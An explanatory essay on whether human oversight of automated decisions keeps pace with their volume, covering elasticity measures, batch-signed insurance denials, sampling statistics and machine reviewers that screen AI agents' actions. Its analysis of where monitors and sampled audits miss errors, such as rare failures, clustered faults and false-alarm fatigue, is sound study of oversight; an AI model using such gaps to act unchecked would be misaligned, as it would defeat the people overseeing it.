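# Does human oversight labour keep pace with the volume of automated decisions?

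## What counts as oversight labour and how to measure it

Banks, online platforms and government agencies now use software to make many decisions that employees used to make one at a time, such as whether to pay a claim, take down a post, block a card payment or demand money back. A caseworker in a benefits office might decide 20 files a day, so if a program decides 20,000, checking them all at the same pace would take a thousand caseworkers. In 2016, the Australian government replaced manual checks for overpaid benefits with an automated system. According to the Australian Senate, the new system produced about 20,000 debt notices a week, roughly the previous workload for a year. The question is whether the number of people checking automated decisions grows with the number of decisions and, where it does not, what happens to the checking.

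### The terms and the formula

Oversight labour is human time, paid or unpaid, spent checking, correcting or stopping automated decisions. Most definitions of human oversight are narrower. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), for instance, reserves the term for deliberate activity by people whom an organisation has assigned to the role and trained for it. That suits a hospital or a bank, but it leaves out a good deal of work by people who would not appear in a staff count. Australians who disputed one of the automated debts had to supply the documents to refute it, so part of the checking moved from salaried officials to the people who had received the notices. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that users of AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools, with little human direction between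 steps) also become overseers, because the agents prompt them for approval while running.

Software that checks other software does not count as oversight labour, however many errors it catches, because it adds no human time. It may, however, reduce the need for human time.

Decision volume is the number of decisions or actions an automated system takes in a period. Coverage is the share of those decisions that a person looks at, and review depth is how thoroughly that person examines each one. If time stands in for depth, a simple piece of accounting ties the terms together:

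review hours = decision volume × coverage × time per reviewed decision

When volume rises and hours do not, coverage or time per case has to fall. How far hours do rise is what oversight elasticity measures:

oversight elasticity = percentage change in oversight labour ÷ percentage change in decision volume

A value of 1 means that oversight labour keeps pace with the volume of decisions. Zero means that it does not respond to volume, and a negative value means that the organisation cut oversight labour while the number of decisions rose, or the reverse.

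Suppose an insurer has 100 reviewers and makes a million automated decisions a month. Some years later it has 150 reviewers and makes ten million decisions a month. Staff has risen by 50 per cent and volume by 900 per cent, so the elasticity of staff with respect to volume is 50 ÷ 900, or about 0.06. If each reviewer has 120 hours a month for reviewing and every decision is reviewed, the time per decision falls from about 43 seconds to 6.5. To keep it at 43 seconds, the insurer would have to leave 85 per cent of its decisions unreviewed.

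For changes this large, the result depends on which formula is used. A logarithmic version, which economists often prefer, gives 0.18 for the same insurer. Both figures are far below 1, but a comparison between two organisations needs the same formula for each. An elasticity of 1 also doesn't necessarily mean that an organisation has the right amount of staff. If the insurer's software improved from 5 per cent wrong decisions to 0.5 per cent while volume rose tenfold, there would still be 50,000 wrong decisions a month, but reviewers would have to find them among ten times as many cases. Elasticity measures whether labour kept pace with volume, but not whether it needed to, which depends on the error rate. Outsiders seldom know that rate.

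### Where a person can stand

The amount of extra labour needed when volume rises depends on when the overseer acts. In one arrangement, a human approves each decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this to a gate, since there is no output without the human act. Every decision is covered, at least on paper, and labour has to grow as fast as volume unless each approval takes less time.

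A person can also monitor a running system and intervene. Baum and Laux call this a switch, because the system produces decisions by default and the person can only prevent or change them. They place the border between gate and switch in the middle of a long-established scale of automation levels, between the level where the computer acts if the human approves and the next, where it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. Although these levels are adjacent, nothing happens if the reviewer at a gate is absent, while every decision goes through at an unattended switch. The workload also differs, since someone watching a dashboard responds to alerts, and the number of alerts depends on where the organisation sets the threshold.

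People in the remaining position, further back, test and govern the system as a whole. They validate a model before and during its use, audit samples of past decisions and set limits on what the system may do. Gaube and colleagues use a hospital to show how this differs from checking individual decisions. A radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient's scan. A system designer watches for a decline in the model's accuracy over many scans and eventually retrains it, while a compliance officer can order retraining based on patient reports. The designer's and compliance officer's work depends more on the number of models and how often they change than on the number of scans. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes two drawbacks of sampling: reviewers see a decision after it has taken effect, when the harm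 may already have happened, and people whose cases fall outside the sample may never learn of an error.

One person can hold several of these positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver has to confirm every lane change (a gate) and may override the car's choice of route (a switch). Emergency braking is too fast for anyone to interrupt, so the driver can only adjust its sensitivity beforehand. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found a similar mixture in interviews with 17 experienced developers who use software-writing agents. The developers set rules before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it live and reviewed the code afterwards.

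Much of the literature calls the gate "human in the loop" and the switch "human on the loop", though usage is loose. Writers also disagree about which positions count as oversight. The EDPS concentrates on real-time supervision, arguing that only there can a person act before the output does harm. Baum and Laux deny that someone who clicks "approve" on everything is an overseer, even where the process cannot run without the click. Both restrictions make sense for writing rules but are awkward for counting. Leaving out the people who validate models would understate the labour at a bank, and leaving out those who approve everything would hide cases where staff are still in place but no longer review the decisions. It is better to count human time in all three positions and measure the depth of review separately.

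### Staffing, expertise and depth

Headcount is the easiest figure for organisations to give, but it can stay the same while everything else about the checking changes. It can therefore differ widely from other measures of oversight, such as the time spent on each decision. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the US health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. An algorithm flagged mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the billed test or treatment, and company doctors signed the resulting denials in batches. Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, with one doctor signing 121,000 of them.

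At that speed, two months of denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At ten minutes a case, they would have taken 50,000 hours. Every denial carried a doctor's signature, so oversight was complete if measured by coverage and professional qualification, but former employees said that the doctors never opened the patient's file. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that doctors denied claims without examining them, but it declined to answer further questions. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, said that reviewing each rejection manually would be an administrative burden. It would also have meant hiring many more medical directors, so the company had to choose between more labour and less thorough review.

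A team can lose expertise while its headcount stays the same. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that this happens to programmers who approve changes to software. As a company adds automated tests, reviewers under time pressure look at whether the tests passed and spend less time reading the code. Over the years, reading code stops being a normal part of the job, and the team becomes less able to check changes. Romanchuk and Bondar base this argument on a model of reviewers' time and attention and did not measure any actual team. Expertise can also rise while headcount falls. A platform that replaces 500 general reviewers with 50 specialists for its hardest cases reduces its headcount and coverage but raises expertise and, quite possibly, depth.

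Depth is the hardest of these to assess. Time per case, the obvious measure, is comparable only within one kind of task. For example, the EDPS notes that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows an offence. Computer logs can record whether a reviewer opened the evidence, but not whether they read it. Agreement between human and machine is also hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The system may usually be right, or the officers may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong.

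Planting errors avoids the ambiguity because the examiner knows the right answer. Security screening software already does this by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and recording whether the screener reacts. The method can only test for types of error that someone has thought of.

### Why the record is hard to read

Calculating an elasticity requires one series for labour and one for volume, but the labour series is usually missing because organisations rarely publish how many people check their automated decisions. Large online platforms in the European Union are a partial exception, because the Digital Services Act obliges them to report on how they moderate content. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), the Danish edition of its EU transparency report, comes with a separate file on human resources. Figures on how closely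 reviewers examine each case are rarer still. Those on Cigna came from an internal spreadsheet. An ordinary audit trail would not have revealed much because, as Romanchuk and Bondar explain, the system logs the same approval whether the reviewer studied the case or glanced at it.

Where reports exist, their definitions vary. The European Commission found that platforms' earlier reports differed widely in format and in how they interpreted the categories of data. A common template took effect in July 2025 and the first reports to use it appeared in February 2026, so any series that spans the change has a break in it. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the new reports of eight large platforms alongside the 630 million individual moderation records they sent to an EU database in the second half of 2025.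 All eight platforms still had faults in formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. Some platforms have also used the word "automated" inconsistently. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram at one time described extensive fully automated moderation in their own reports but entered no fully automated actions in the database.

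Coverage also depends on what counts as a decision. For a trading algorithm, a decision is an order to buy or sell; for a platform, it is a post; for an insurer, it is a claim. For an AI agent, it may be a tool call, a single step such as opening a file or running a command. The choice of unit can change coverage by orders of magnitude. Suppose a platform's software scans a billion posts and removes a million of them, and staff check 50,000 of the removals. Coverage is 5 per cent if only removals count as decisions, but 0.005 per cent if leaving a post up also counts. This makes levels of coverage hard to compare across fields. Elasticity is easier to compare because it uses percentage changes, so the units cancel out, but only if each series keeps the same definition throughout.

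Outcomes offer some indirect evidence about the quality of the checking. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), written by three Meta employees, proposes a test that needs only two numbers from a platform's own files. If a platform reverses a removal on appeal, on the same evidence and by the same standard, it has conceded a mistake, so successful appeals set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. In the paper's example, a platform with a declared limit of 3 per cent errors makes a million removals and reverses 47,000. At least 4.7 per cent of the removals were therefore wrong, and the platform exceeded its limit, however few users appealed. The evidence would fail to show that the platform exceeded its limit only if more than 36 per cent of the reversals were made for reasons other than error, such as goodwill.

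The test works in only one direction, because a low count of reversals may mean either few mistakes or few appeals. Cigna, for example, expected only 5 per cent of patients to contest a denial from its system. Outsiders can also seldom apply the test. EU law requires platforms to publish an indicator of accuracy but, as Agarwal and colleagues note, it neither defines accuracy nor requires a target in advance.

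### Three views

With records this patchy, people who study or run automated systems hold quite different expectations about what happens to oversight labour as volume grows.

- Human checking falls behind: software multiplies decisions faster than organisations can add human time, which is why Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call human oversight "dangerously inelastic".
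- A few people can oversee many decisions, provided that they test the system as a whole and that machine reviewers pass them the cases that need human judgement.
- Staffing follows law and liability: organisations pay for overseers when a statute demands human oversight or when mistakes cost them money, whatever the volume.

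## The view that human checking falls behind

### A fixed team and a growing caseload

The simplest argument for this view is that reviewers have a limited number of working hours. Ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on cases have 3,600 minutes between them. If 360 cases come in that day, each gets ten minutes. At 3,600 cases, each gets one minute, and at 36,000, each gets six seconds, about enough to read a summary and press a button. Giving ten minutes to each of 36,000 cases would take 1,000 reviewers. If the original ten still spent ten minutes on each case they reviewed, they would leave 99 per cent of the files unopened.

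Romanchuk and Bondar use this arithmetic to make a claim about responsibility. They define G as the number of decisions needing approval that a system generates in a given time, and H as the number that a person can meaningfully verify in that time. To verify a decision meaningfully, the reviewer must have the time and the original material to work out what it does and how it could go wrong. If this takes ten minutes per case, H for the team of ten is 360 a day.

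As long as G is no larger than H, the person who signs a decision can also understand it. Above a ratio of G to H that Romanchuk and Bondar call τ, the time per decision drops below the minimum needed for understanding. They argue that review then changes in kind instead of getting gradually worse. When G far exceeds H, only "ritual review" remains, in which people approve decisions they do not understand. They call this condition a responsibility vacuum, in which somebody has the authority to decide but nobody has the capacity to answer for the decision.

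This argument doesn't depend on automation bias, since a reviewer who distrusted the machine completely would still have only six seconds. Better tools and training would raise the volume at which reviewers fall behind, but a system that can multiply its output would exceed that volume too. Romanchuk and Bondar see three options, all with significant drawbacks. An organisation can limit the number of decisions, make someone answerable for whole batches or for the system, or let the system decide and accept the liability.

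The conclusion depends heavily on the conditions Romanchuk and Bondar set: every decision needs its own recorded human approval, nobody takes responsibility for a whole batch, the organisation puts speed ahead of thoroughness, and mistakes are expensive or impossible to reverse. They also hold H fixed, although they accept that it can grow at most in proportion to staff. They therefore describe what happens to approval if hiring does not keep up, without establishing whether it does. They also assume the sudden change at τ. If the ten reviewers may skip cases, they can still examine 360 of the 36,000 properly. Romanchuk and Bondar say their claim holds whatever the value of τ, so it does not predict the caseload at which the change would occur.

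### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini and colleagues offer an economic reason why organisations might not hire enough reviewers. They compare what it costs to have a machine do a task with what it costs to have a person verify the result. In the simplified version of their model, tasks lie on a scale from 0 to 1 according to how hard they are to automate, and i is a task's place on that scale. The cost to automate is

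c_A(i) = i ÷ K_C

where K_C combines computing power with the knowledge that a machine can draw on. Harder tasks cost more, and every task gets cheaper as K_C grows. A company automates a task once c_A falls below w, the wage cost of having a person do it. The cost to verify is

c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) ÷ S_nm

Here t_fb(i) is the feedback latency, the time it takes to discover an error. That may be milliseconds for a program that fails to compile and years for an investment. S_nm is the checkers' stock of experience ("nm" stands for "non-measurable", since no metric captures this kind of skill). An experienced checker can often foresee an outcome without waiting for it. In the formula, Catalini and colleagues count both the hours a checker spends reading and the period during which the checker remains answerable for an undiscovered mistake, so a task can be very expensive to verify even if the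 active work takes ten minutes.

The last ingredient is B, the most that a company will pay to have an output checked. Four quantities follow:

- m_A is the share of tasks for which c_A is below w, so that automation pays.
- m_H is the share of tasks for which c_H is below B, so that checking is affordable.
- Δm, the measurability gap, is m_A − m_H.
- s_v, the verifiable share, is the share of tasks that meet both conditions.

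Suppose a person costs $100 per task (w = 100) and the company will pay up to $20 for a check (B = 20). Let t_fb(i) = 2i, so that errors take longer to appear in harder tasks, and let S_nm = 5. A check then costs 100 × 2i ÷ 5 = 40i dollars, which is less than $20 for the easier half of the tasks, so m_H = 0.5. If K_C = 0.004, the machine is cheaper than the person only where i is below 0.4, so the company can afford to check everything it automates.

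If K_C grows tenfold, even the hardest task costs only $25 to automate, so automation is worthwhile for every task. Checking costs the same as before, so half of all tasks are now cheap to automate but too expensive to check. If the checkers' experience then falls from 5 to 4, a check costs 50i dollars and the share of tasks that are affordable to check falls to 0.4, even though the machine and the budget are the same.

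| Situation | m_A | m_H | Δm | s_v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K_C = 0.004, S_nm = 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| K_C = 0.04, S_nm = 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| K_C = 0.04, S_nm = 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The verifiable share is 0.4 at both the start and the end. It covers everything the company automates at the start, but only two-fifths of what the company automates by the end.

Catalini and colleagues argue that a company often has good private reasons to automate uncheckable tasks rather than leave them to people. For the task at i = 0.6, after the growth in computing power and with experience still at 5, the machine costs $15 and a check costs $24. If one output in 20 is wrong and each error does $800 of damage, an unchecked output causes $40 of damage on average, so a check that catches every error is worth paying for. But if the company pays for only half of the damage, it expects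 to lose $20, and skipping the check saves it $4. Its total cost is then $35, compared with $100 for a person, and the other $20 of expected damage falls on customers or the public.

Catalini and colleagues call the harmful part of this output a "Trojan Horse" externality, because it passes the visible tests while the damage stays hidden. They calculate it by multiplying the amount of machine labour by the share that nobody verifies and by how far the machines have drifted from what people intended. Companies spend less on checking when they have to pay for less of the damage. They also benefit from each other's checking, through shared tools and knowledge of what goes wrong, so each has a reason to leave the work to others.

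In the model, a company's best budget for checks still rises as it runs more machines, because more machines expose it to more losses. Human checking falls behind only if that budget rises too slowly or there are too few people worth hiring.

### Where future checkers come from

Catalini and colleagues expect a shortage of such people, for two reasons. They call the first the missing junior loop. People learn to judge work by doing it, often in routine junior posts, and those are the posts that companies automate early. In the simplified model, experience changes each year by

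T_m + T_sim − d × S_nm

where T_m is the share of time that people spend on work a machine could learn to do, T_sim is the share they spend on simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience is lost. The stock settles at (T_m + T_sim) ÷ d. With T_m at 0.5, no simulated practice and a loss of 10 per cent a year, it settles at 5, the starting value in the example above. If machines take over a fifth of the hands-on work, T_m falls to 0.4 and the stock eventually sinks to 4.

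The stock declines slowly and would still be about 4.4 after ten years, so a company could stop training juniors and see little change in its checkers for a long time. If practising on simulated cases teaches as much as real work, the same arithmetic implies that raising T_sim to 0.1 would offset the whole loss. Catalini and colleagues recommend such practice but caution that machines can also learn any task that people can simulate perfectly.

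Their second reason is what they call the codifier's curse. When an expert corrects a machine's output, the correction becomes training data, which lowers the cost of automating similar tasks. An expert who refuses to take part gains little, because a competitor with similar knowledge will do the work for a fee. Catalini said in a 2026 interview, Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, that this happens first in software, where feedback is fastest and automated tests are most common. He expects it to spread to fields such as legal due diligence and medical triage.

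The curse widens the range of tasks that machines take on, and so the range that people have to check, without making anyone worse at checking. One could also use the experts' corrections to train machine reviewers, which would make checking cheaper. Catalini and colleagues distrust that solution because a reviewer built like the system it checks is likely to share its errors.

The argument about lost experience also has a problem. Catalini and colleagues suggest that experts' pay may rise faster than their speed. If so, a more experienced checker costs more per task under the formula for c_H, and a loss of experience would make checking cheaper, whereas the junior loop requires it to become more expensive. The loop works if pay stays the same, or if it rises because experts have become scarce. The paper mentions scarcity but does not model how it determines wages.

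The evidence on whether junior posts are disappearing is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the US payroll company ADP. By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed work. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and most of the difference came from reduced hiring. These findings fit the junior loop. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the researchers do not present the figures as an estimate of AI's effect.

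Other researchers doubt that employers are singling out juniors. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. A general slowdown in hiring hurts young people most because they are looking for a first job.

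In a survey for *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026), managers at 1,435 German firms expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced staff, and to reduce their hiring of beginners even more. The researchers had predicted that managers would expect to hire more experienced staff. In an experiment within the survey, some managers considered standardised tasks and others considered tasks that required judgement. Those who considered judgement tasks were less willing to use AI in place of a new junior, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, but attached only 0.15 points more importance to human oversight. If these managers do as they say, some beginners will still learn through complex work, but firms will not add experienced staff to check the machines.

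Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, builds a model in which beginners learn practical skills by working alongside experts. Automating entry-level tasks can slow this learning even if the number of beginners stays the same, because it may move them away from the best experts. Technology that brings more beginners to those experts has the opposite effect. None of this research measures the number of checkers. Losing a junior post at an accounting firm means one fewer future checker only if the firm would later have assigned that person to check automated work.

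### Testing the assumptions

Both papers are theoretical and include little or no measurement of oversight staffing, so neither can show that reviewers in an actual organisation have fallen behind. Their predictions depend on the assumptions that the cost of checking falls more slowly than the cost of doing the work and that each decision needs its own check.

*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theoretical paper on how companies buy services from AI agents, also assumes that agents reduce the cost of producing work more than the cost of defending it. In *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI test of models on professional tasks, human experts took 404 minutes on average to complete a task, at a cost of $361. Assessing a model's version took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5 produced its version for about 76 cents, 1/474 of the expert's cost, so checking the work cost over a hundred times as much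 as producing it.

The saving depended almost entirely on whether anyone checked the work. Without review, GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the expert. When an expert reviewed each result and redid the work if the model's version was not better than the expert's, the process was only 1.12 times faster and 1.18 times cheaper. Newer models need fewer corrections, but Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that even an instant, flawless model could make this process at most about 3.7 times faster, because review alone takes 27 per cent of the expert's original time.

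These figures show why skipping the check is tempting. But they come from a single period, so they can't show how the two costs change over time, which is what the assumption is about. They also leave out the review that human work often gets, and so overstate the extra expense of checking the machine.

MIT Sloan's press release *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes the time a person needs to check AI's work as "fixed by biology". The model is less rigid, since better monitoring tools can reveal errors sooner and so reduce t_fb. Catalini and colleagues also accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are far easier to check than to produce. The assumption that checking time is fixed is strongest for work such as corporate strategy, where a mistake may take years to show and only experience helps people spot it earlier, but many of the decisions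 that organisations automate in bulk are more routine.

The assumption that each decision needs its own check is weaker. Lijo works out how long a sensible reviewer would spend on a draft, given how often drafts are wrong. In his example it takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, while an error that slips through costs 600 minutes later on. Checking then pays only if more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10) of the drafts are wrong, which is about 0.85 per cent. Above that threshold, the best checking time in minutes is

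5 × ln(error rate ÷ 0.85 per cent)

This comes to about 12 minutes a case for a machine that is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and about 50 seconds for one that is wrong in 1 per cent. The team of ten could therefore handle about 290 cases a day from the worse machine and about 4,350 from the better one without neglecting any. A fall in the time spent per case could mean that reviewers are cutting corners or that the machine has improved.

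When a machine's error rate is below the threshold, checking individual cases costs more than it saves. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low, reviewers would have to audit about 352 cases of the same kind and find no errors. They would need to audit the same number whether the machine goes on to decide 360 cases a day or 36,000.

Fewer checks still mean more uncaught errors as volume grows. With 36,000 decisions a day and an error rate of 0.8 per cent, 288 wrong decisions would go out daily. If each took up ten hours of someone's time, the total would be 2,880 hours, and Lijo's rule is good for everyone only if whoever decides how much to check takes those hours into account. The rule also requires an accurate estimate of the error rate. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer, giving it briefs of nine figures each to check against company accounts. When he told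 it that 3 per cent of the briefs contained an error, although 30 per cent did, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief than when he gave it the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Human reviewers may behave differently, but a person relying on an outdated audit could make the same mistake.

People who think a few overseers can handle many decisions argue that not every decision needs its own check, and they expect machine reviewers to make checking cheaper. Catalini and colleagues agree that experts will have to work from samples once the volume is large enough, but they regard this as rationing. The other side considers sampling reasonable if the sample is good and the errors it misses are tolerable.

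Those who think that staffing follows law and liability can accept both assumptions, but they deny that a company's private interest determines how much it spends on checking. In the worked example, a law that made the company pay the full $800 for each error would raise its budget for a check from $20 to $40. With experience at 5, almost every task would then be cheap enough to check. If experience had already fallen to 4, the hardest fifth of tasks would still be too expensive to check, and the company would also need better checkers.

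## The view that a few people can oversee many decisions

People who think a small team is enough would have a few of an insurer's 150 reviewers check a random sample of its ten million monthly files to find out how often the software is wrong. A machine reviewer, meaning a model that checks another system's decisions and blocks or escalates some of them, would go through the rest.

Not everyone who holds this view supports both machine review and sampled audits. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), Emre Kazim, who co-founded the AI governance company Holistic AI, argued that people should set the rules and thresholds, design the routes for escalation and answer for the results, while "one AI watches another". Kazim, whose company has a commercial interest in the matter, denies that sampled audits are real oversight for systems that change so fast. The mathematics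 of sampling supports such audits more than Kazim allows.

### How large a sample has to be

Suppose an auditor picks n decisions at random, examines them all and finds no errors. If the software's true error rate is p, each decision has a probability of 1 − p of being right, and the probability that all n are right is (1 − p)^n. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. The auditor can therefore look for the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

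(1 − p)^n = 0.05

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a guide for small medical trials, gives the exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Taking logarithms of both sides leads to a simpler version. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

An auditor who finds no errors in n checks can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 3,000 clean checks, the limit is 0.1 per cent. The 352 clean audits in Lijo's example come from the same calculation, with a limit of 0.85 per cent.

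Drug companies use the rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require this because a drug may cause a side effect that none of the patients studied had. If none of 3,000 patients had a seizure, the risk could still be as high as one in 1,000.

The formula does not include the number of decisions the software makes, so 3,000 clean checks give the same limit for a million decisions as for a billion. The limit is lower only when the sample is a large part of the total. For 10,000 decisions, it would be 0.08 per cent. At ten minutes a case, 3,000 checks take 500 hours, about a month's work for four reviewers. If the team does the same number of checks every month while the volume of decisions multiplies, its oversight elasticity is zero.

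A small sample also allows more thorough review. An insurer could spend an hour on each of 3,000 files, but not on each of ten million. Thoroughness matters because the rule holds only if auditors recognise every error they see. If they notice only half, the limit after 3,000 apparently clean checks rises from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

A single error in 3,000 checks raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 0.16 per cent. The tables in *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, show that measuring a rate precisely takes far more checks than showing that it is low. If the true rate is 1 per cent, an inspector needs about 29,800 checks to expect an upper limit of 1.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and about 113,200 to expect one of 1.05 per cent. These are large numbers for a small team, but they don't grow with the volume of decisions either.

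### What a low error rate leaves open

An error rate of 0.1 per cent means 1,000 errors in a million decisions and a million errors in a billion. An audit of a sample would look the same in both cases, because sampling can show that the error rate is low but does not limit the number of people harmed.

To keep errors to 1,000 or fewer at any volume, an overseer has to show a lower error rate as volume grows. For a billion decisions, the rate can be at most one in a million, and showing that takes three million checks that find no errors. The sample needed is three times the volume divided by the number of errors tolerated, so it grows in proportion to volume (an elasticity of 1). Whether labour has to keep pace therefore depends on whether the aim is to limit the error rate or the number of errors.

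Defenders of sampling can answer that the benefits grow with volume too. People expect a hospital with ten times as many patients to have more complications. This is a good answer where software takes over decisions that people were already making and makes as many mistakes as they did, but it is weaker where automation creates decisions that nobody would otherwise have made. The Australian debt system sent so many more notices than officials had that, even at the same error rate, many more people would have received wrong demands.

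Random sampling can also miss rare failures. If software makes a disastrous mistake once in 100,000 decisions, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 3 per cent chance of including one, though a billion decisions would contain about 10,000 such mistakes.

Sampling can also miss errors concentrated in a small group. Suppose that 1 per cent of an insurer's customers have an unusual type of policy. A sample of 3,000 will include about 30 of them, and if all 30 cases are clean, the upper limit on the error rate for that group is still about 10 per cent. The software could be wrong for one in ten of these customers and still meet the overall limit of 0.1 per cent.

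The checks also have to be independent of one another. If an auditor draws 3,000 files from 100 batches of 30, and a fault tends to spoil a whole batch, the sample is closer to 100 independent checks than 3,000. The limit is then about 3 per cent. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for deciding whether an AI agent is reliable enough to use, requires the statistics to treat cases that share a patient, a customer or a site as a group.

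Errors can also cluster in time. A sample from before a software update is poor evidence about what the software does afterwards, and this part of Kazim's complaint is reasonable. An insurer that changed its software every week and audited each version would need 26,000 hours of checking a year, or about 18 reviewers. That labour grows with the number of systems and the frequency of changes. It would be about the same for 100,000 decisions a week as for ten million, because 3,000 checks are a small part of either total.

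### Putting the checks where mistakes cost most

Reviewers who check a purely random sample of decisions spend most of their time on cases where little is at stake. They can instead select cases by risk. The expected harm a check prevents is the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm the error would cause and by the chance that the reviewer spots it. Reviewers do the most good by prioritising the cases where this figure is highest relative to the time the check takes.

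Suppose an insurer has a million claims, 990,000 small and 10,000 large, and its software gets 1 per cent of each kind wrong. A mistake costs $50 on a small claim and $5,000 on a large one, so the 9,900 errors on small claims cost $495,000 and the 100 errors on large claims cost $500,000. If reviewers can check 10,000 claims and catch every error in them, checking all the large claims saves $500,000. Checking 10,000 claims chosen at random from the full million saves about $10,000.

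Banks apply the same principle when they sort their models into risk tiers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version for Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software. The agent can read and search files without approval because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the user's project, since the user can review the edits later through version control. A machine reviewer first checks most other actions, including commands and anything that reaches outside the project. Anthropic, which develops both the agent and the reviewer, sorts actions largely by whether a mistake would be easy to undo.

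If the insurer relies on sorting by risk alone, the number of reviewers it needs can still grow with the number of claims. If its business grows tenfold, it will have 100,000 large claims, and checking all of them will take ten times as many reviewers. The sorting can also be wrong. An insurer that never checks small claims won't discover that some were more serious than their value suggested, such as a refused payment for a cheap but essential medicine. If it reserved 300 checks for randomly chosen small claims and found no errors, it could at least be fairly confident that the error rate among small claims was below 1 per cent.

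### What a machine reviewer leaves for people

Sampling finds errors after decisions take effect, whereas a machine reviewer can check every decision beforehand. The amount of work left for people depends mostly on how often the machine raises a false alarm.

Suppose a company's AI agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A machine reviewer catches 89 per cent of the dangerous actions, the same share that Claude Code's classifier blocked in the test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The reviewer also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless actions. People then have to check 89 correct flags and 9,999 wrong ones. At five minutes each, the wrong flags take 833 hours, which is a full eight-hour day for 104 people, and the correct flags take one more person.

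This takes far fewer people than reviewing every action at the same pace, which would take about 10,400. But more than 99 of every 100 flags are false alarms, even though the reviewer judges 99 per cent of harmless actions correctly. Harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 10,000 to one, so even the 1 per cent that are wrongly flagged far outnumber the dangerous ones.

The number of flags is

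flags = N × d × c + N × (1 − d) × f

where N is the number of actions, d the share that are dangerous, c the share of those that the reviewer catches and f the false-flag rate. Everything on the right is multiplied by N. If the rates stay the same, human work grows exactly as fast as volume.

| Actions a day | False-flag rate | Flags a day | Full-time staff | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
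| 1 million | 1% | 10,088 | 105 | 11 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,089 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 million | 1% | 100,880 | 1,051 | 110 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 10,889 | 113 | 110 |

If volume rises tenfold and the false-flag rate falls to a tenth of its previous level, staff rises from 105 to 113, an elasticity of about 0.01. This is the best case for a small team. But the company has to cut the rate by the same factor with every further tenfold rise in volume, and the number of missed dangerous actions still grows with volume.

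Computer security teams have worked with odds like these for years. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research, cites measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to a real attack, the same one in 10,000 as in the worked case. Analysts who face long runs of false alarms start to suppress whole categories of alert or skim by the severity score the software assigns. Researchers have built many systems to filter and rank alerts before people see them, but few of the survey's 87 main studies come from working security teams. Most of the others used public test data or simulations.

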